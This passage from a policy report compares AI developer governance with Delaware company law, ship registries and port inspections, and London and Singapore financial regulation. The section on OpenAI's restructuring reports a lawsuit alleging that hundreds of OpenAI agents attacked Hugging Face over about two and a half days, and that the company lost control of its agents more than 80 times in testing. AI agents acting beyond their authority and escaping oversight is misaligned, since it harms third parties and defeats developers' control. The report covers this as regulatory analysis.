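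Delaware has not yielded on everything. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would no longer obstruct companies that force investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. Delaware had just passed a law that effectively forbids this, and the commission's chairman said he was disappointed and urged the state to reconsider. Federal arbitration law may override Delaware's law. Mark Roe, of Harvard, argued in 2003 that Washington had always been Delaware's most important competitor, because Congress can take over any part of company law it cares about. A middle power that hosts an American developer has the same problem, and it has less influence in Washington than Delaware, which elects two senators.

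Nearly all of Delaware's corporate clients stayed although other states offered looser law, which is encouraging for a testing hub. But they had reasons to stay besides the rules themselves, including familiar courts and contracts and investors who prefer Delaware. A new AI testing service has none of these advantages yet. Delaware also weakened its rules even after a century in the lead, which is discouraging.

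### Frontier developers as Delaware companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary Delaware corporations. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped that status within about a year, and became part of SpaceX in 2026.

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must act in its shareholders' long-term interest. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty is easy to meet, because the law requires only that directors be informed and disinterested and make a decision that a sensible person could approve.

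Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed much smaller investors to sue. Its February 2026 funding round valued it at $380 billion, so a 2% stake was worth $7.6 billion. Now an investor with $2 million in shares can sue if they think the board neglected safety or profit.

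The public benefit corporation form thus gives a board that wants to delay a dangerous model a good defence against angry investors, but does little to compel a reluctant board to do so. Such a company only has to report to its shareholders every two years on the public benefit it provides, and a majority of them can normally vote to turn it into an ordinary corporation. Anthropic supplements this form with a trust that chooses most of its directors. OpenAI has additional obligations because two attorneys general insisted on them.

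### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later created a company, which it controlled, to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own part of it and fund charitable work in fields such as health and education.

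Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when the plan was known only from news reports. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that the public learned of the review through a brief she filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She hired outside lawyers and, as financial adviser, Moelis, the bank from the 2024 case. She also worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings spent the following months on the details, and on 28 October 2025 she issued a statement that she did not object.

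Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI agreed to in return:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and follows the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
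- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives its information on safety.
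- The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff for its mission.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, would have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The third and fourth conditions go well beyond what Delaware requires of any other public benefit corporation. A board that only has to balance profit against safety can defend almost any decision, but one that must ignore profit has to justify a hasty release on safety grounds alone.

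Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also identifies several weaknesses. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly supervise themselves. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI had not published the document that defined the committee's exact powers. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold within fifteen years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed. The rule about ignoring profit doesn't cover lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's may also conflict.

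Jennings had this power because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Nobody holds that position for an ordinary company, so Anthropic could have rewritten its charter without asking her. Incorporation mattered because it made OpenAI a Delaware charity. Delaware got its terms because OpenAI wanted to change what happened to charitable assets and could not take the question to a more accommodating state, not because Delaware had attracted OpenAI with good courts and then demanded more.

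California obtained nearly the same terms as Delaware, although OpenAI had never incorporated there. California's charity law covers nonprofits from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI. Both attorneys general get regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' notice of any change of control, according to Not For Private Gain. Under the California memorandum, any dispute about its terms must go to the San Francisco courts. OpenAI also promised the California Attorney General that it would stay in the state, but that promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law.

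In the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), the governor said he was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home". Delaware collects at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax from the company, so money can hardly explain his pride, but a state that advertises itself as the home of famous companies may not want to quarrel with one. The settlement's conditions suggest that Jennings still bargained hard. It is harder to judge whether she or her successors will enforce them.

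### A year later

OpenAI met the one-year condition with seven weeks to spare. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the board and safety committee of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation, he attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. He and Kolter are therefore two directors who serve only the nonprofit. California's memorandum words the condition slightly differently, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit. If "current" meant the directors of October 2025, Christiano would not count, though the Delaware wording clearly allows a new appointment.

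The two boards still overlap heavily. Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both in July as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock-market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well, and calls this the bare minimum.

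Christiano is unlikely to be a quiet board member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also advises the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has recused himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

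The attack on Hugging Face in July was an earlier and harder test of the conditions. The safety committee's most striking power is to stop a release, but the attack involved experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees development, so it could have asked how the company contained its tests. It is not publicly known whether it did. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that shortly before the attack, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks.

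Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face hack, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Later that month California's attorney general, Bonta, sued both the company and the nonprofit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has withheld most of the details.

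Neither state appears to have enforced any of the 2025 conditions so far. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business that misleads or endangers people there, so he could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had never been a charity or promised him anything. The conditions may still help him, because he can ask what the nonprofit's directors did with their powers. Delaware's subpoena could lead to the same question.

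A state can also start questioning a developer without being its legal home. In August 2026 Alabama ordered OpenAI, which is neither incorporated nor headquartered there, to appear before the state's attorney general in an investigation of deceptive trade practices, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026).

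## Ship registries: lax flags and port inspections

Alabama could demand answers from OpenAI because people in Alabama use its products. Countries have a stronger version of that power over ships in their ports. Since 1982, European officials have worked under a joint system to board foreign ships in their harbours, check them against international rules and stop the worst from leaving, whatever flag they fly. By then, countries with lax rules had been competing to register ships for decades, so shipping shows both the effects of such competition and what can limit it.

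### How an owner picks a flag

A merchant ship must have a nationality, which its flag shows, and the law of the flag state applies on board. An open registry sells its flag to foreign owners. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020), a study of how shipping companies avoid liability, describes a ship that is Liberian in international law, although it belongs to a Greek group, has no Liberian crew or finance and never calls at a Liberian port.

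A shipowner usually begins by setting up a company to hold one ship. If the ship causes an oil spill, the victims can sue a company with few other assets. Vuillemey found that about 90% of the registered owners of the world's larger ships owned a single vessel in September 2020. The owner then compares registries on fees, taxes and rules about crew. Some countries require shipowners to employ their citizens, while open registries let them hire wherever wages are lower. Banks want a flag state whose law will protect their mortgage on the ship. Owners often change flags later, and the average ship in Vuillemey's sample flew 2.7 flags in its life.

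Panama's registry attracted American shipowners in the 1920s, partly because passenger ships under its flag could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, helped set up Liberia's registry in 1948, and the Marshall Islands began competing for foreign ships around 1990. American companies run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands on behalf of their governments. A registry brings these small countries revenue without requiring a large port.

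By a definition based on a trade union's list, flags of convenience covered 30% of the world's tonnage in 1980 and 55% in 2019. The share for all open registries rose from 42% to 75%. Among container ships, it rose from under 20% to 82%. Vuillemey followed the same ships and owners over time and found that much of the increase came from owners switching flags. They switched more often when freight rates were low, which suggests they were trying to cut costs.

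### What the flag state should enforce

Most safety rules for ships are international. Governments negotiate conventions on safety and pollution at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, and on seafarers' working conditions at the International Labour Organization. According to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026), the flag state is mainly responsible for making its ships comply. A registry can therefore attract owners by leaving a convention unratified, or by ratifying it and doing little to check compliance. Ireland offered technology companies something like this light checking under European privacy law.

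The law of the sea also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In 1999 an international tribunal held that other countries could not refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because the link was missing. This ruled out the most direct remedy, which was to stop recognising Greek-owned ships registered in Liberia as Liberian.

A flag state earns registration fees, but oil spilled by its ships usually lands on another country's coast. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Cornwall. Vuillemey thinks the spills of the 1960s and 1970s led many tanker owners to move to flags of convenience early, presumably to limit their potential liability. By 1980, open registries already had about half of the world's tanker tonnage. So the owners' first response to the spills may have made the problem worse.

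### Inspections in port

Another Liberian tanker, the *Amoco Cadiz*, broke up off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European countries then agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, which took effect in 1982. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia has been suspended since May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

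An inspector boards the ship and checks its certificates, equipment and crew contracts. If the inspector finds serious defects, the ship stays in port until the owner fixes them or arranges to have them fixed elsewhere, and the owner loses income every day it waits. Inspectors apply the conventions even to ships from countries that never ratified them, which removes much of the benefit of registering in those countries.

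The members also share their results in one database. Every ship has an IMO number that stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes, so a ship that Dutch inspectors detained cannot get a clean record in Italy by changing its name. Owners still try to limit the damage. Vuillemey found that a ship was more likely to change its flag, name, operator and registered owner in the three months after a detention. Some of the changes in registered owner only moved the ship to a new subsidiary of the same group.

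According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*, inspectors made 16,474 visits to 14,554 ships in 2025. They found defects on 9,879 visits, detained ships on 688, and banned 19 ships from ports in the Paris MoU region. They can ban a ship that has been detained several times, leaves port in defiance of a detention, or fails to go to the agreed repair yard.

Private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Norway's DNV, also inspect ships' hulls and machinery for a fee, and many flag states let them issue the official safety certificates. Liability insurers normally want a certificate from a society they trust. The weakness of this system is that the shipowner pays the society and can switch to a more lenient one.

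Under the Paris MoU, when a ship is detained for something its classification society should have caught, inspectors count the detention against the society and publish the totals. Over three years, DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273. A similar count might be the most useful thing AI testing could borrow from shipping. It would show buyers how often an independent inspector later found serious faults in models that each tester had passed, which would tell them more than a tester's claim that its test for dangerous capabilities is rigorous. The inspector would need access to the models and could not take a fee from the developer.

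### A race to the middle

DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, asked whether open registries had weakened rules on safety, labour and the environment. She found what she calls a competition for the middle ground. Open registries raised their standards under pressure, while traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries with looser rules for ships that would otherwise have left.

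In her account, the pressure works through exclusion. Shipowners want a cheap flag, but they also want to trade, and others can make trade difficult for ships with low standards. Port inspectors can detain these ships, unions can take action against those that breach international labour standards, and governments can refuse goods, such as fish, obtained in breach of international agreements. Each of these reduces the saving from a lax flag without changing any law in the flag state.

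Recent evidence on the largest registries supports her. MaritimeCyprus' *ICS updates the Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* summarises the shipowners' own table, which scores flag states on 19 criteria. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each miss at most one. Port inspections are a harder test, because shipowners have an interest in the table's results and some criteria, such as attendance at IMO meetings, are easy to meet.

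### How the Paris list works

The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists using three years of inspections. A flag is white if its ships' detentions fall below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93),

where N is the number of inspections. The first term is the number of detentions expected if inspectors detained 7% of the flag's ships, the yardstick the members chose. The square root measures how far chance alone would typically move that number. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets the limit so that a flag whose true rate was exactly 7% would get onto the white list by luck only about one time in twenty. The 0.5 is a small correction for counting in whole ships. Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives the limit above which a flag is black.

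Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven per cent of that is 401.2. Subtracting 31.8 (1.645 × 19.3) to allow for chance, and 0.5 as a continuity correction, gives a limit of 368.9 detentions. Panama had 338, so it is on the white list. The same calculation for Liberia's 6,319 inspections gives a limit of 408.5, and Liberia had 276 detentions. Both limits match those in the annual report.

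| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,727 | 27 | 1.6% | 103 | 139 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 9 | 22 | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 26 | 46 | Black |
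| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 11 | 25 | Black |

South Korea's ships do better than Panama's, yet South Korea is on the grey list. Its unrounded limit for the white list is 8.6 detentions, and 219 inspections are too few for the formula to rule out chance. A large registry needs a much smaller margin.

The yardstick is also lenient. Inspectors detained ships on about 4% of visits across all flags in these years, and both Panama and Liberia were above the average in 2025. With a 4% yardstick, the Marshall Islands would stay white, Liberia would be grey and Panama would be black. The members plan to introduce a new method in July 2027. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so none of these rates comes from a random sample of a country's fleet.

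A ship counts as "low risk" only if it has a white flag, its flag state has gone through an IMO audit, and the ship, its manager and its classification society have good records. Low-risk ships normally go two to three years between routine inspections, while high-risk ships face one about every six months. Fewer inspections save owners time and trouble, so registries can attract them with a white flag as well as with low fees.

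It also makes each owner's conduct matter to the others. Another 31 detentions over three years would have put Panama on the grey list and taken low-risk status from every Panamanian ship, including the well-kept ones. This gives a registry good reason to expel its worst ships. Singapore runs one of the ten largest registries and has one of the cleanest records in Europe's ports, so a small state can evidently build a large business on a strict reputation. But ships that strict registries expel can register elsewhere.

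### Flags for the last voyage

Vuillemey studied what happens to ships once they have no more ports to visit. He collected the histories of 1,715 merchant ships above 50,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) that ended their working lives between 2000 and 2019. Nearly all of the scrapped ships went to beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers cut them up by hand. This injures and kills people and leaves toxic waste in the sea, but owners get a good price for the steel.

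Of the 1,674 ships that ended in a scrapyard, 504 changed flag in their last three months. The share was 4.9% in 2000 and zero in 2005, but reached 63.6% in 2018 and 55.2% in 2019. Palau, which has fewer than 20,000 people, supplied more than half of these flags in 2019. The owner typically sells the ship to a "cash buyer", who renames and reflags it for its last voyage to the shipbreaking beach. The original owner can then claim not to have known where it was going. The new flags had much worse detention records than the old ones and had ratified far fewer conventions.

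Shipowners have continued to change flags before scrapping their ships. The French environmental group Robin des Bois, in *Voyage between Worse and Better*, counted 206 ships scrapped in mid-2023, of which 100 had changed flag for the last voyage. Registries compete for this business with cheap packages, according to Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*, and some do not ask the buyer to set up a shell company.

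DeSombre's argument explains this well. Palau's place on the black list makes its flag expensive for a ship that trades with Europe, but a ship on its way to be scrapped on a beach in Bangladesh will not face another European inspection. In the relocation model, the chance of exclusion has fallen to zero, so even a small saving is enough to justify changing flags. Since the end of 2018, the EU has required large ships flying its members' flags to be recycled at approved yards, but an owner can avoid the rule by changing the ship's flag.

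Vuillemey's figures cover only very large ships, and his tests of why owners change flags are weaker evidence than his counts. Owners who had just lost a ship at sea were somewhat more likely to move others to flags of convenience, but the result is weak and disappears under the wider definition. Still, the growth of last-voyage flags is hard to explain except as evasion.

### The shadow fleet

Sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela have produced a large group of tankers that avoid Western ports and insurers. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates their number at about 1,000, or 15 to 20% of the world's tanker fleet, though estimates vary widely with the definition. The Paris MoU's report warns that such ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside the inspection system.

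Some shipowners now fake flags instead of buying them, using forged certificates or fake government websites. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. By November 2026 the IMO had identified 587 false-flagged ships, up from 529 in April (Schuler 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Nearly 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags, and some of the countries named on the forged papers have no international registry.

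Pressure on registries has had some effect. *Russian flag refuge* (Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, 2026) reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned Russian shadow vessel from their registries, and that Panama has cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025. Many of the expelled ships turned to false flags. But a ship with a false flag is stateless, and a warship may board it on the high seas. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force did so for the first time in the Arabian Sea, boarding the tanker *Soufia 1*. After a series of detentions, the number of Russian shadow vessels with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026. The IMO's count of falsely flagged ships rose over much of the same period, but it covers ships of every kind and depends on when countries report them.

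Many of the Russian vessels then moved to Russia's own flag, which 107 vessels joined between January 2025 and June 2026. European pressure works on Barbados because it can lose business by ignoring Europe. Europe can't pressure Russia this way, and Russia's registry gives the ships legal protection without much supervision.

The risk of relying on port inspections became clear in June 2026, when the sanctioned tanker *Caroline Bezengi* ran aground in an Omani marine reserve with about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil. By August the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). FleetLeaks reports that the ship's registered owner had dissolved, its flag state had suspended the registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward. Poor maintenance may not have caused the accident, since the tanker had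 reported what seemed to be a blast three weeks earlier, but without an owner or insurer, Oman was left with the cleanup.

The ordinary trade has problems too. The detention rate in the Paris MoU region rose from 3.86% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025, and it has stayed above its levels just before the pandemic. The Paris MoU found no single kind of defect behind the increase. Better targeting of bad ships could raise the rate, but the organisation sees a possible decline in standards.

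### What could act as the port for AI

Port inspections work because ships have to come to the inspectors, who can detain them, and because their owners will want to use the port again. Three groups could conceivably put similar pressure on AI developers.

Large markets are the closest match to ports, since a developer wants to sell to European customers as a shipowner wants to unload in Rotterdam. The EU can fine a developer or order it to stop selling, but it has no equivalent of a ship to detain. Excluding a developer also hurts the EU more than detaining a ship does. Inspectors can detain hundreds of ships a year because another ship will carry the next cargo, but a country that shut out the best AI model might have no equal replacement if the frontier premium is large.

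Cloud providers and data centres have a lasting physical presence, so inspectors could visit them repeatedly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers an arrangement in which a country imposes duties on the computing companies within its borders. OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi would give the Emirates this kind of influence over the models OpenAI runs there. But while a tanker has to enter port to deliver oil to Rotterdam, a developer that disliked the inspections could serve the same customers from a data centre in another country, with a slightly longer delay.

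Advanced chips physically cross borders, and very few companies make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that countries should not be allowed to import advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would put strong pressure on a country building its first large data centres. But chips work for years after import, so if a country relaxed its rules after delivery, the agency could do little except refuse the next shipment. The power would also belong mostly to the United States and the few other countries in the chip supply chain.

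Frontier AI also reverses the roles. In shipping, small states such as Liberia and Palau sold the flags, and rich countries with large markets ran the ports. In frontier AI, the United States and China are in effect the flag states, and the countries that would like to inspect are mostly middle powers. Shipping therefore gives good reason to think that Europe could discipline a lax AI hub in the Caribbean, but much less reason to think that it could discipline California. Russia's tankers are a warning about what happens when the flag state is a large power that does not mind being excluded.

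### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) sets out the fullest plan for applying this logic to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, for meeting international standards of oversight. Governments would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, so a hub with lax oversight could keep its AI companies only by damaging its other exports.

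There are precedents for monitoring countries in this way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the IMO, its counterpart for aviation, and the body that sets standards against money laundering, and suggests that monitoring may be needed where states have reasons to undercut one another. Certifying countries also lets governments regulate their own companies, which most would prefer to foreign inspection.

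Judging by shipping, certifying a country is not enough on its own. The Paris MoU requires the IMO audit for low-risk status, but it also counts what inspectors find on the ships. Panama and Liberia have both passed the audit but differ in their detention records. An AI organisation that examined only laws and regulators would miss a country that never enforced its excellent laws. The Paris formula would not help much either, because a flag needs around fifty inspections without a detention to fall clearly below the white limit, and few countries will have fifty frontier models to inspect.

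The trade ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car part. Requiring documents from exporters would add work for honest firms, and dishonest firms would forge them. Shipping has had forged certificates for years, even though a ship is a single large object with a permanent number.

The most serious gap is that border inspections can't stop a model that is used over the internet. A developer in an uncertified country can sell a model's answers online to a customer in Lyon. The customer could also run an open-weight model at home. Governments could extend the ban to services by forbidding their banks, hospitals and ministries to buy from uncertified countries, and by telling payment companies to block payments to developers there. That might work against a developer in a small haven, since its customers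 could buy elsewhere. But if the organisation refused to certify the United States, the same ban would cut those institutions off from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

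## London and Singapore as financial regulators

Banks can send money abroad as easily as AI developers can send a model's answers, and neither passes through customs. Regulators still have strong control over foreign banks, because a bank needs a country's permission to serve customers there. Singapore's ministers cite their financial centre as evidence that foreign companies will come to a small place they trust. London is the older and larger example, and its regulators have been stricter than their rivals at some times and more lenient at others.

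### How a licence works

In Britain, running a regulated financial business without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and customers can usually get out of their contracts. Banks and large insurers get their authorisation from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, and most other firms from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Singapore has one regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank. Before granting a licence, these bodies examine the applicant's capital, systems and senior managers. Afterwards they can send in inspectors, impose fines, ban individuals from the industry or withdraw the licence.

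A foreign bank also has a supervisor at home. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, first agreed how home and host countries should divide the work. If the bank opens a subsidiary, which is a separate local company, the host country supervises it much like a domestic bank while the home country supervises the whole group. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so the host has to rely on the home supervisor to judge whether the bank is solvent.

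This arrangement failed with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, it did much of its business from London, and no supervisor had a full view of it until regulators closed it for fraud in 1991. The Basel Committee then set minimum standards under which a host country can refuse a bank whose home country does not supervise the whole group properly. The proposal to certify countries for their oversight of AI is similar, but the banking standards are much easier to enforce, since the host only has to turn down an application.

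The Basel Committee's rules have no legal force until countries adopt them, so their effect depends on which countries back them. In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Japanese banks, which held much less capital relative to their assets, faced the prospect of having to meet the minimum in New York and London even if the Japanese government objected. By July 1988 the whole committee had agreed on a minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and more than a hundred countries later adopted the standard. This is London's clearest success in raising standards abroad, and it was achieved jointly with the United States.

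### Dollars outside America

London's modern role in finance began with a gap in American rules. Catherine Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (1998) describes how Midland Bank offered 1⅞% interest on thirty-day dollar deposits in 1955, when an American rule, Regulation Q, stopped banks in the United States from paying more than 1%. The Bank of England noticed and let Midland continue. American banks soon opened London branches to borrow dollars that their head offices could not bid for. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that the Eurodollar market grew from roughly $9 billion in 1964 to $46 billion in 1970.

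Britain kept its own residents under strict exchange controls until 1979 but exempted foreigners' dollars. It gave up very little by doing so, and if the new market made credit harder to control, this mainly affected the United States.

The United States eventually gave way. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the interest ceilings, and the next year the Federal Reserve let banks in the country keep separate books for foreign customers, exempt from some domestic rules. High inflation had made the ceilings hard to defend anyway. They had mostly hurt small savers, so people who think competition between governments is healthy can fairly cite this case.

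Singapore sought the same business in 1968, when it allowed Bank of America to take dollar deposits from foreigners and exempted the interest from tax. It offered relief from other countries' rules well before it had a reputation for strict supervision.

### "Light touch" before 2008

Until the financial crisis, a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), supervised almost all of British finance. By law, it had to consider London's competitive position, and politicians often reminded it to do so. In November 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". In January 2007 a McKinsey report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing ground to London, partly because financial firms preferred the British approach to regulation.

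The American insurer AIG ran much of its Financial Products unit from London. The unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a loan or bond fails, and at the end of 2007 they covered more than $500 billion of debt. Banks bought most of the swaps, by value, to reduce the capital they had to hold, since the Basel rules treated loans with this protection as safer. The swaps that ruined AIG covered only about $78 billion of securities, built largely from American mortgages. Insurers had to set money aside for claims on ordinary policies, but swaps did not legally count as insurance.

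It is hard to say which supervisor failed. AIG's derivatives unit wrote many of its contracts through a French bank that AIG owned, which put them under the French authorities. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small American agency that mostly dealt with savings banks, supervised the whole group. Britain's FSA had a minor role, although many of the traders worked in London. When the mortgage securities behind the contracts lost value, AIG's customers demanded collateral it could not supply, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. The American government's commitment eventually reached $182 billion. The government recovered the money with a profit, but for several years American taxpayers carried the risk of trades that AIG had arranged in London.

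Lehman Brothers is a clearer example of regulatory arbitrage. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give a legal opinion that certain short-term loans counted as sales. It got the opinion from an English firm, under English law, and ran the trades through its London subsidiary. The trades took about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008, when investors most wanted to know how much it had borrowed.

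Britain also had to rescue its own banks. Official support peaked at £1.16 trillion, according to the National Audit Office, mostly in guarantees but including £133 billion in cash. In the FSA's 2011 report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, FSA chairman Adair Turner described steady political pressure to be "light touch" and to protect London's competitiveness. But supervisors in Germany and the United States made many of the same mistakes, so competition between centres was at most one cause.

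### Tightening, then a duty to compete

Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013, split its work between the two present regulators, and left competitiveness out of their duties. The largest banks had to move ordinary British deposits into a separate company by 2019 to protect the deposits from investment banking losses. Rules that took effect in 2016 made senior managers personally answerable for failures in their areas.

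The banks did not leave in large numbers, though HSBC, one of the biggest, considered it. In April 2015, after complaining about British taxes and rules, it announced a review of where to put its headquarters. That July the chancellor, George Osborne, said he would cut the levy on banks' balance sheets and, from 2021, stop applying it to British banks' business abroad, which was most of HSBC's. He made up for some of this with a new tax on bank profits. HSBC decided in February 2016 to stay. Its threat to leave may have led to the tax cut, but it still had to separate its British deposits from its investment bank.

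The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 returned competitiveness to the regulators' remit by giving both a secondary objective to help the British economy, and financial services in particular, grow and compete internationally. They can pursue it only where it is compatible with their main duties and with international standards, and they must report on it every year. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the latest Basel capital rules by a year, to January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do and had taken competitiveness into account. Regulators rarely cite a rival's rules so openly as a reason for delay. But the rival was the United States, and Britain might well have waited even if no other financial centre had been trying to attract its banks.

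### What other countries took from London

In 2016 the FCA opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which a firm can try a new product on real customers before it has met all the usual requirements. The firm applies with a plan and must show that the product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test. The FCA assigns it a case officer, and may grant a restricted licence, waive particular rules or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. The firm then serves a limited number of customers, typically for up to six months, with safeguards such as compensation if something goes wrong. In the first two rounds the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of the 50 went on to test.

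Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly after a British regulator introduced the idea. A World Bank survey published in 2020 counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries and territories, and Singapore's was one of the first. The EU's AI Act, adopted after Britain left the EU, now requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI.

Some evidence suggests that the sandbox helps firms. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared firms in the sandbox with similar firms that entered later or not at all. Entrants raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any rose by half. But investors' interest is a poor measure of whether customers are safer. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska have called sandboxing "riskwashing", meaning that the regulator's involvement makes risky products look sound.

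Governments copied the sandbox partly because it is cheap and places no requirements on firms that stay out of it. They would be less willing to adopt a compulsory safety test. Although they use the same method, governments do not accept one another's results, so a firm that has finished a test in London still needs a licence in Singapore.

Accounting standards are harder to export. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, writes rules for how companies report profits, debts and assets. In 2002 the EU decided to require its listed companies to use them from 2005, and more than 140 countries and territories now require them for most listed companies. The EU needed a common rule book and did not want to adopt America's, so it was convenient that the board had finished standards and no government behind it. A small state with a good AI test would hope for much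 the same opportunity.

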